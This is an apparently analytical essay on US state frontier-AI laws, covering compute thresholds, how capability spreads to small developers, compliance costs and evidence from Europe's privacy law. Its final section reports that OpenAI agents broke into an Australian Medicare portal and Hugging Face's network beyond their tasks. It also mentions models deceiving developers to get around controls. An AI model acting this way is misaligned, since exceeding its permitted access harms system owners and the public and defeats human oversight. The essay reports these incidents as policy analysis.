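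Developers can improve a model's results by giving it more time to work on each question. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did better on many tasks when it used more computing power to answer, and that computing does not count as training. Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon took the same approach. Within a few months, OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that probably fell below the threshold, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. Developers can also run hundreds of small models together, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is safer than one large model.

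Training compute has also become harder to count. It used to be a reasonable simplification to look only at the main training run, which accounted for roughly 99 percent of the total. By mid-2025 observers thought that later training took 10 to 20 percent, and many expected the share to grow. A regulator now has to answer some awkward questions:

- Developers use one model to write training material for another. Does the computing that produced the material count?
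- A training run often crashes and restarts from a saved copy. Does the repeated work count twice?
- If a model keeps learning after its release, does all the computing that customers use count as training?
- If a frontier model discovers a cheaper way to train, and its developer uses the method to build a small model, does the small model count as a frontier model too?

Legislators could answer all of these questions, but states might answer them differently. The same model could then be covered in Illinois but not in New York, although both states set the threshold at 10^26. A company near the threshold would have an incentive to choose a counting method that put it just below, at 9.8 × 10^25 for example, and regulators would have to inspect its records to challenge the figure.

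This problem is less serious for the largest developers, whose biggest models may exceed the threshold by so much that the method hardly matters. It would be worse for a smaller laboratory near 10^26, which would have to pay lawyers and engineers to find out whether it had any duties.

The state laws already follow part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's advice, since their thresholds depend on a company's revenue as well as its model. But under New York's law, a large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, meaning those above 10^26 operations. OpenAI would be a large developer, but if it released another small model like o3-mini, its mandatory framework might not have to cover that model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a statute could use a model to decide which companies to regulate and then cover everything risky that those companies do. That would deal with a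 small model from a large developer, but not a similar model from a company that had never passed the threshold.

### Other ways to draw the line

Bommasani and other experts who advised California in 2025 compared four kinds of threshold: properties of the developer, such as its number of employees; the resources used to make a model, including training compute; what the model can do; and its effect on the world, such as how many people use it. They considered compute the most attractive measure of resources for now, but thought most regulation should combine it with another measure. They were sceptical of general measures of a developer's size.

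Each alternative has a different flaw. A threshold of 50 employees would exempt a small team with an extremely capable model but cover a staffing agency that had trained a harmless one. A threshold based on users would cover a popular model that took little computing to train but miss an unreleased model. Test results come closest to measuring danger, but as Warner's July bill showed, a startup cannot easily tell whether its coding model counts as dangerous until the government has settled on the tests.

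The experts also expected any figure to go out of date. BCLP's *From veto to victory* quotes their March 2025 draft, which called for thresholds to be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification." SB 53 combines compute with revenue, as they advised, but its thresholds are not as easy to update as they wanted. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with an annual report by the Department of Technology, so any change now needs a new statute. Ziosi includes the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

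### How many models will pass 10^26

Few developers have crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed it, and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the same figures and adds that the projections assume current trends continue.

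These forecasts count models, and each large developer releases several. If 20 companies trained ten models each, there would be 200 models but only 20 frontier developers. Some of those developers would have less than $500 million in revenue and so have only the lighter duties under state law. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the state laws will soon burden hundreds of startups.

A threshold of 10^26 operations will probably stop marking the frontier as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a training run that size costs $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years. In four years the same run would cost $25 million, which a startup could afford after one good funding round. By then the leading developers might be training with a hundred times as much computing. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the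 law's annual review as a response to this kind of expansion.

### How quickly capability spreads to small developers

A threshold that separates large developers from small ones helps safety only while the large ones have the most dangerous models. Small developers can catch up by training more efficiently, using a larger model's answers as training data, or downloading a model someone else trained.

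Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If it halves every eight months, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 27 months and 10^24 in about 53. The translation company could then match today's frontier model in about four and a half years without increasing its computing. Across the plausible range, it could take from less than three years to nearly eight. The frontier would have moved on by then, but a model that can help somebody design a virus would still be dangerous.

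The best-known example of a capable model trained with far less computation than the American threshold of 10^26 operations is DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. By the rule of thumb above, V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, and it competed with leading closed models from earlier that year. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. The company also had thousands of chips and a hedge fund behind it, so V3 does not show that a ten-person company could have built such a model for $5.6 million.

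Training a model on a larger model's outputs, known as distillation, can be far cheaper. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview, then less than five months old, on some competition mathematics.

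However, the Alibaba model already had most of the necessary ability, and the researchers were training it for a narrow kind of problem. In an earlier study from 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its confident style much more readily than its accuracy. Distillation seems to work best when a developer starts with a strong downloadable model and wants to improve a specific skill, which is still worrying if that skill is finding software vulnerabilities.

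Downloading a model is the quickest way to catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by between five and 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using a broader index, it put the average lag at about three months. It also found in 2025 that a model small enough to run on a single high-end gaming chip could match frontier models from six to 12 months earlier. The lag has varied so much that these figures are only a rough guide to late 2026. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of downloadable models, since developers can tune a model for a well-known test.

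Epoch's three months is roughly how long a startup waits before it can download a frontier model, not how long it needs to train its own, because most of the strongest downloadable models come from large companies such as Alibaba. A small firm training from scratch with a tenth of the computing power would take about 27 months on Ho's trend, and it would also need the same methods and data as its larger rivals.

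This evidence partly supports both sides of the argument about size. New dangers will usually appear first at a large developer, so reports from those companies could give hospitals and software makers a few months' warning. But once a comparable model is available to download, a law that applies only to large developers does not cover the small firms and criminals who use it. The California Legislature anticipated this in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

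### Which way the threshold should move

A computing threshold meant to cover the most advanced developers has to rise as they build larger models, but one meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger has to fall, because developers need less computing each year to reach that level. If Ho's trend continues, a threshold of 10^26 that was right for the second purpose in December 2026 would have to fall to 10^25 by about March 2029.

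SB 53 mostly has the first aim. The Department of Technology must keep the law's definitions focused on models "at the frontier" and on "well-resourced" developers. It must also follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes, so California could adopt the FRONTIER Act's money thresholds if Congress passed them.

The FRONTIER Act is less consistent. It directs officials to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and to account for improvements in training methods. Those improvements would often justify lowering the computing threshold, but the bill allows officials only to raise it.

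California may soon extend its rules to more developers. In November 2026 the state government recommended stricter rules, and *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) advertises "baseline standards for all AI developers." Taken literally, that would include the translation company and perhaps the legal-software firm. AB 1, the December bill that would allow emergency shutdowns, is narrower. It would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The European Union's strictest rules for models use the same figure. Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports the bill, says that its meaningful restrictions would fall only on frontier laboratories.

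If the threshold were lowered to 10^25, the translation company would still be below it by a factor of ten, and both laboratories in the table already exceed the present threshold of 10^26. Only companies with models between the two figures would gain new duties. Sacks's complaint that a threshold of 10^25 would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley is exaggerated for firms that only build applications. It has some merit for startups that train their own models, because they will be able to afford runs of that size long before they can afford 10^26.

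A legislature could lower the computing threshold and still spare those startups the expensive duties. It could ask every developer above 10^25 operations for a short report and an account of any serious incident, and require audits only from those that also spend $1 billion on AI, even if they have no sales. Officials would then learn about a small company's dangerous model, but they would need some power to act on that information.

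## Whether special rules entrench large companies

Critics of special rules say they protect large companies from competition because each added duty is harder for a small firm to meet. If a state asked for a short report from every developer that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, a large company would give the job to lawyers it already employs, while a startup might have to hire its first one. A fixed compliance cost also takes a larger share of a small firm's budget. A rule that costs $2 million a year to follow takes 10 percent of a $20 million budget but only 0.02 percent of a $10 billion one.

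This reasoning assumes that the law covers both companies. California's SB 53 imposes its most expensive duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and $2 million is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company just over that threshold. A company at the bottom of the large tier in the July FRONTIER Act has spent $1 billion on AI in three years, so $2 million a year would add 0.6 percent to its spending, 30 times the share that a $10 billion company pays. The rule still favours the $10 billion company over its nearest challengers, but the sums are small for all of them, and the $20 million company pays nothing.

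A law that exempts startups can still help large companies. Investors who can't predict what the law will later require of a startup may put their money elsewhere, even if the startup is exempt today. Large companies may lobby for rules that match what they already do or that keep rivals out. And a developer that has to comply may pass its compliance costs on to the startups that use its model.

Price increases would probably add little to a startup's costs. If a developer with $500 million in sales raised prices to recover $2 million, a startup that pays it $5,000 a month would pay $20 more a month. Contract terms could cost more. If the developer required each customer to document how it uses the model, and a startup's outside lawyer needed 20 hours at $400 an hour, the startup would owe $8,000. That is more than four days of the budget of Engine's average early-stage startup.

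### Web vendors after Europe's privacy law

Much of the best evidence on regulation and competition in technology comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce on May 25, 2018. It applies to nearly every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, whatever its size.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for tasks such as showing ads and counting visitors. They visited the sites repeatedly during 2018 through a connection that appeared to come from France. One week after GDPR enforcement began, the sites were using 15 percent fewer vendors, and they had mostly kept the big ones. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9 percent kept Google's.

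The researchers measured concentration by squaring each vendor's percentage share of the market and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000 on this index, and 100 equal vendors score 100. The index rose from 146 to 171, or 17 percent. Without Google and Facebook it fell slightly, so those two companies account for the whole increase.

By the end of 2018 the index had returned to its starting level, although advertising was still 6 percent more concentrated than before. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until late 2020, and websites may have learned that they could ignore parts of the law. The number of vendors per site had also been growing for years, which makes the later figures hard to interpret. The study is good evidence of a sudden shift towards large vendors, but it can't show what strict enforcement would have done.

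A website that shares visitors' data with a vendor takes on legal risk under the GDPR, which probably explains why sites preferred well-known vendors. SB 53 gives a bank no such reason to avoid a small AI developer, because it places no duties on the bank. The AI LEAD Act would give the bank a reason, because it makes buying from a solvent developer safer. A legislature could therefore exempt small developers from every duty and still drive away their customers by making it riskier to buy from them.

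### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and cut the entry of new ones by 47 percent. Of the 650 German app developers it also surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

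Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had begun its first big purge of outdated apps at about the same time. Apple, which had always removed old apps, saw no similar drop in the number available. This is a serious objection to the claim about departures, but it matters less for new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that entry fell by about half in Apple's store too. However, entry began to fall before enforcement began. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, which is plausible, but something else may have affected both stores. Nearly every app came under the law, so there were few unaffected apps for comparison.

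The apps that left had few users. The loss of new apps probably mattered more, because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate, using an economic model, that consumers will eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

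Most of these developers are like the company whose recipe app runs on somebody else's model. The state frontier laws do not apply to that company, so the 47 percent figure does not predict their effects. It is a better warning about use-based laws that apply from a company's first day. If such a law deterred half of all new AI applications, the public would lose some excellent ones.

### Investors who stayed away

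*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals in Europe, the United States and elsewhere from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of deals in EU companies fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States. The fall was 30.3 percent for companies up to three years old, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021).

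Deals with foreign investors fell by 22 percent relative to the United States, and deals with investors from the company's own country fell by 12 percent. The larger drop among foreign investors suggests that uncertainty was part of the cause, since an investor in Boston knows less than one in Berlin about how strictly German officials will enforce a law. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) added a comparison between industries that depend heavily on data and those that do not. In the data-dependent European industries, financing rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by a relative 19.2 percent.

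Comparing Europe with the United States can exaggerate the damage to Europe if investment moved from one to the other. Suppose each had 100 deals and ten of Europe's moved to America. Europe would have lost 10 percent of its deals, but it would now have 18 percent fewer than America. Jia and colleagues found a similar decline relative to the rest of the world, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

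An exemption for small firms would not fully prevent this kind of loss, because startup investors are betting on growth. But a $2 million cost that comes when the company has $500 million in sales should hardly affect their decision to invest. Investors have more reason to fear a threshold that legislators may lower, or wording so unclear that a firm cannot tell whether fine-tuning a model makes it a frontier developer. Clear drafting would help such a firm more than a slightly higher threshold would. Jia and colleagues warn against applying their figures to other laws.

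*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of data regulation, cites estimates that the GDPR reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1 percent and raised overall production costs by 0.1 to 0.6 percent. It describes these effects as modest but treats the heavier burden on small firms as well established. It recommends reserving the hardest duties for the largest companies, as American laws on frontier AI try to do.

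### French firms with 49 employees

A law that exempts small firms can also discourage them from growing. When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and give the labour ministry detailed information about its staff, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that many had 49 employees and far fewer had 50. The United States did not have the same rules and showed no such drop.

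Based on the size of the bulge and the shortage of larger firms, the estimated cost of the rules to a covered firm is equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Small firms gain because the rules lower wages but don't apply to them. Workers lose the most, and large firms lose somewhat. The total loss is about 3.4 percent of GDP in the main estimate and 1.3 percent if wages can fall freely, so much of the loss comes from the unemployment that results when they can't.

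These results are evidence against the claim that regulation always helps the biggest firms. But they also suggest that regulation can protect those firms by keeping potential challengers small.

A laboratory near a revenue threshold has much less reason to stop growing than a French workshop with 49 employees. If it earns 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, and crossing $500 million costs it $2 million a year, another $10 million in sales covers that cost. Only a company that expected to stop between $500 million and $510 million would gain by staying below the threshold. Computing thresholds are easier to stay under, since a developer can end a training run just below 10^26 operations and have a model that is hardly any weaker. Because AI laboratories employ so few people, frontier laws could not affect national wages as the French rules did.

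The United States has many exemptions of this kind. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) tried to find out which firms bear the burden of compliance. They scored 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the scores with government data on the staff and wages of about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. On their most cautious measure, the average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance.

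The share was highest for firms with around 500 employees, at 47 percent above that of the smallest firms and 18 percent above that of the largest. Exemptions help explain why the smallest firms pay less, and large firms save money by giving the work to specialists. The researchers found no sign that inspectors treat firms differently by size.

The study leaves out some costs that matter to startups. It doesn't separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules, it excludes fees for outside lawyers and accountants, and it can't count companies that never opened because the rules deterred their founders. Its percentages cover all American regulation, so they don't predict the cost of an AI law. But an AI law should produce the same pattern, with the heaviest relative burden on companies just above a threshold. Under a frontier law, few people would call such a company small, because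 it would be a laboratory with sales of, say, $600 million.

### What AI laws cost

Evidence on AI laws themselves is much more limited, and much of it comes from people who had already taken a side. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules, but not costs to developers.

The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter European rules, estimated the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It used the toughest version then under negotiation, which was not the final law. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who is sceptical of such laws, asked chatbots to read American rules and estimate how many hours of work they would require. He began with Californian and federal proposals in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). His later articles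 covered New York's frontier law (*Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, 2025) and a broad California bill on automated decisions (*The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*, 2025).

| Rule | Estimated cost per company | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| EU foundation model rules, 2023 draft | About €824,000 for a model of 10^24 operations; €1.4 million at 10^26 | The Future Society, from interviews and assumed salaries |
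| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 version | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year; 280 to 1,600 a year afterwards | Rinehart, from chatbots |
| Proposed federal reports on large models | About 333 hours a year | Rinehart, from Commerce Department figures for up to 15 companies |
| California's proposed rules on risk assessments and automated decisions | About $28,600 to $39,600 in the first year | Economists working for the state |
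| California's AB 1018, September 2025 | $2 million to $6 million over ten years | Rinehart, from four chatbots |

The European figures suggest that compliance is largely a fixed cost. A model trained with 10^26 operations takes a hundred times as much computing as one trained with 10^24, but complying costs only 1.7 times as much. The Future Society puts compliance at 0.07 percent of the larger model's total investment and 1.34 percent of the smaller one's, and calls both negligible.

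But those percentages are low partly because the assumed investment, nearly €61 million for the smaller model, includes buying the chips and a year's pay for half of OpenAI's 2022 staff. A startup that rented its chips and spent €6 million would pay about 14 percent of that for the same compliance work. The conclusion that strict rules would not hinder anyone at that scale therefore depends on no developer spending so little, and DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million training run a year later suggests that some could.

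Rinehart's method has an obvious weakness: it relies on chatbots' guesses about paperwork, not observations of people doing it. The guesses varied widely. For the federal reporting rule, one chatbot's first-year estimate was 280 hours and another's was 1,140. He presents the figures as a check on official estimates, which is reasonable because officials often rely on personal judgment. One executive quoted in a trade newspaper put the federal rule's cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

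His estimate for New York is imprecise but useful, because he opposed the bill and still arrived at a small number. At the $148 an hour he quotes for cybersecurity consultants, the highest first-year figure comes to about $416,000, or 0.08 percent of $500 million in sales. The version of the bill he assessed also required outside audits. New York has since dropped that requirement and, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, moved the law closer to SB 53.

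Differences between states add some work. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York has a registration programme for developers and lets regulators write further rules, while California does neither. If California, New York, Illinois and the federal government each required 2,810 hours of work with no overlap, the total would be about $1.7 million, a third of one percent of $500 million. Annual audits would cost extra. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, calls such costs "a rounding error" for frontier companies. He founded DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google, so he has no obvious reason to favour large companies. He gives no figures, but the estimate above supports his claim.

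The costs of use-based rules look very different. State economists estimated that California's proposed rules would cost a company up to $39,600 in the first year, or about three weeks of the average early-stage startup's budget. A company with no staff for the work would spend about $160,000, or nearly three months' budget, at the consultants' rates that Rinehart quotes. Many startups are too small for California's privacy act to cover, and the state narrowed the rules before finishing them in 2025. AB 1018 would cost $200,000 to $600,000 a year, or between 30 and 90 percent of the average early-stage startup's annual budget, if the chatbots' estimates were roughly right and the bill applied to it.

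The usual European cost estimates also concern particular uses of AI. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17 percent. Researchers behind the original calculation have said the 17 percent applies only to companies that start with none of the required practices. A maker of medical software should already have many of those practices, because medical device law requires quality controls.

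The complaint that AI laws crush startups is therefore much more convincing when it concerns laws that regulate how AI is used. Ball similarly warns that relying heavily on assessments by deployers spreads paperwork across the whole economy. So an ordinary startup would gain little if Congress displaced SB 53 but left state rules on hiring or lending software in place, which is roughly the bargain in the July FRONTIER Act.

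### Chips, data and staff

Compliance is a small part of the cost of competing at the frontier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-2 as $50,000, GPT-3 as $2.1 million and GPT-4 as $41 million. It also cites a prediction of $1 billion for models in training in 2024 and $10 billion for the next generation. A rule that cost $2 million to comply with would have stopped anyone from building GPT-2, but it would have added 5 percent to the cost of GPT-4 and would add 0.02 percent to a $10 billion run.

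Few companies can pay for computing on that scale. In November 2024 the heads of Microsoft and a16z published a joint statement, *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024). In it, Microsoft said it was making investments in infrastructure "that only a Big Tech company with our scope and size can afford". It presented this as good news for startups, which can rent what Microsoft builds. Renting is cheaper than building, but it makes a startup depend on a company that sells competing products.

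Investment deals can deepen that dependence. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported on the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investor's cloud services, and the cloud companies gained access to sensitive technical and business information. No safety law created these terms, and exempting small developers from such a law would not change them.

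Data is expensive too, partly because of general law. Google agreed in 2024 to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its content, 30 times the $2 million compliance cost. A copyright settlement as large as Anthropic's $1.5 billion one would bankrupt nearly any startup. If courts decide that developers usually need licences, copyright law could entrench large companies far more than SB 53 does. Horowitz and colleagues ask for public collections of data and for freedom to train on copyrighted works. Both would help small developers, but the second would do so at authors' expense.

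Skilled staff are also expensive. The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs uses a salary of about €425,000 for a researcher who tests models for dangers, taken from the top of the pay range in an Anthropic job advertisement. That salary would use up well over half the annual budget of Engine's average startup. A rule requiring every developer to employ such a researcher would hurt small firms badly, because they would be competing with Anthropic and Google for the same people.

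Defenders of startups could fairly answer that a new barrier still matters when the others are high, since it adds to them. But training a frontier model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a reporting duty will rarely decide whether a company that wants to do so exists. A company building an application may need only $50,000 and a few months, so $39,600 of paperwork could easily be its largest barrier.

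### Whether rules can help small firms win customers

Some supporters of regulation think it could help startups compete. A hospital choosing between two models can't easily judge which is safer, so it may buy from Google because Google is well known. If a trusted auditor had examined both, the hospital could choose the startup's model with more confidence. The startup would come out ahead if the contracts it won this way brought in more profit than the audit cost.

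Bommasani and colleagues list competition among the things that greater transparency can advance. The European Commission makes a related claim for its code of practice for foundation models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission promises "increased legal certainty" and less administration to companies that follow the code, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025). The law firm adds that following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, so the certainty has limits. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, thought the heaviest duties in that draft were mostly feasible for big companies, but this does not show that small ones could meet them.

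Some evidence from outside AI suggests that certification helps companies. In a 2010 study of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared firms that had adopted the quality management standard ISO 9001 with similar firms that had not. Companies earn the certificate through an outside audit. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Matching the firms makes this more convincing than a plain comparison, but ambitious managers may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to expand.

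Web vendors' experience under the GDPR is less encouraging. When customers became worried about the law, they turned to Google. Small vendors had no widely trusted certificate to show that they were just as safe, so the study does not test what a good audit would do. It does suggest that clear duties alone won't make customers trust an unfamiliar company. Vendors of privacy-compliance services did benefit, since Johnson and colleagues found that the use of these services more than doubled. AI laws may likewise create a market for startups that test models or prepare reports.

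Small developers would gain most from a voluntary audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, a startup outside the top tier would not have to hire a licensed verifier, but it might choose to if it hoped to sell to hospitals. But large customers might then demand the audit from every supplier, making it a fixed cost even though the law wouldn't require it.

### Who backed which bills

In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all criticised or opposed California's SB 1047, the strictest American AI bill of its time to reach a governor's desk. If large AI companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors, one would expect them to have supported it. The startup investors a16z and Y Combinator also criticised or opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made many of them, wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI laboratory, said California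 should probably pass it.

SB 53 divided the companies again. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, while OpenAI had asked Newsom to let developers meet California's requirements by following federal or European arrangements. In Europe that July, Meta refused to sign the code of practice, but the French startup Mistral signed it. These positions do not fit a simple contest between large companies that want rules and small ones that do not. Horowitz and colleagues had already shown Microsoft and a leading startup investor both asking to regulate misuse and avoid new burdens on development.

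David Sacks nevertheless accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening people. Regulatory capture means that an industry, or some companies in it, uses regulation to its own advantage. Anthropic's draft federal bill is some evidence for his accusation, since its threshold of 10^25 operations would cover smaller competitors. The company's support for SB 53 is evidence against it, because that law spares smaller developers the most expensive duties and is therefore poorly suited to keeping them out of the market.

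There is better evidence that companies have weakened laws, since the state proposals that passed are those CSIS found closest to existing industry practice. This may reflect sensible caution about a new technology as well as lobbying. Either way, the large companies already had most of the staff and documents SB 53 requires when it took effect, whereas a laboratory that reaches $500 million in revenue in 2028 will have to create them.

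Companies and investors have also spent money on elections. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and a16z were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments that opposes much state regulation of AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. A startup with $55,000 a month cannot spend on this scale, so legislators mostly hear about its interests from investors and much larger companies.

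Legislators can test a company's motives by asking which amendments it would accept. A company that wants information about dangerous models should be willing to let small developers file a two-page report instead of paying for an audit, while one that wants to keep out competitors would insist that every developer pay for the same audit.

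## What happened where governments chose one approach or the other

In December 2025 Australia decided to rely on its existing laws to govern AI, and Britain has mostly left AI to the regulators it already had. SB 53, a California AI law, took effect in January 2026, and since August 2026 the European Union has been able to fine companies that break its rules for foundation models.

The results of these choices are hard to compare because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and sell much the same models everywhere. An Australian law may have little effect on how OpenAI trains a model, while a Californian law may protect Australians. The laws are also very new. But in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models broke into an Australian government system and then into Hugging Face's network, and officials had to respond with whatever law they had. For each government, one can ask whether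 the law covered the conduct, whether anyone could enforce it, whether it applied before the harm, and whether it gave officials the information they needed.

### Australia's bet on existing law

In 2024, the Australian government proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, but its later National AI Plan dropped them. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* quotes the plan's statement that "established laws remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". The law firm MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* lists these laws, which include privacy, consumer protection, copyright, workplace and online safety law.

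The plan also aimed to attract investment in AI. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released*, call the decision on guardrails a major reversal, but say leaving the legal system mostly alone made sense given the plan's main goal. The government set aside A$30 million for an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test models and advise on small changes to the law. Three months later, the institute was still recruiting and the government had scrapped a proposed advisory body of AI experts, according to Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*.

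On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been assigned to research medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or other personal information.

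OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. OpenAI had taken 83 days to tell the government, which took another nine to tell the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator. In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay.

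Australian law covers this kind of break-in better in principle than in practice. Unauthorised access to restricted data is a crime, but prosecutors normally have to prove that the offender intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. They can attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, but this would be hard to show if OpenAI's staff only wanted a report on medical spending. Consumer law is not much help either, because Services Australia was not a customer OpenAI had misled.

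The law on reporting had a simpler defect, which is that it puts the duty to report on the victim. Australia's privacy law requires an organisation to report a serious breach of the personal information it holds, and its critical infrastructure law requires operators to report serious attacks on their own systems. Services Australia had not noticed the breach, so it had nothing to report, and no Australian law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone. A company that expects to be sued has a reason to keep quiet, so raising damages without adding a duty to report could make this problem worse.

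The breach is weaker evidence for the guardrails that Australia abandoned. The 2024 proposal focused on matters such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight, and none of its ten guardrails was mainly a duty to report incidents to government. The guardrails might not have applied to an unreleased model that an American company was running for its own purposes. No one can tell from one breach whether Australia's reliance on existing law made OpenAI less careful, since the company probably didn't have Australian law in mind when it designed the agent.

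The Australian government has changed its plans. It set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the new laws may require AI companies to report security breaches by their products and may tighten oversight of data centres.

A reporting duty would suit small developers better than an audit would, because a startup would have nothing to report unless its product broke into a system. The main difficulty would be detecting a break-in. OpenAI discovered the breach by searching an enormous archive of its agents' activity, and a ten-person company may not keep such records or have anyone to read them.

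### California's first year with SB 53

California already had a reporting law, SB 53, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. But the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The law's definition of a critical safety incident excludes a loss of control that injures nobody. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception increases catastrophic risk, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside the definition too. Developers therefore probably didn't have to report two of the year's most alarming incidents, even though legislators wrote the law largely to learn about such incidents.

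SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, defined incidents more broadly. Developers would have had 72 hours to report any incident that increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request. The Hugging Face attack might have qualified, although lawyers could have argued over whether it made a critical harm more likely. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now thinks the narrower one was a mistake.

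Few people defend the present definition. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as a critical first step and say California must ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

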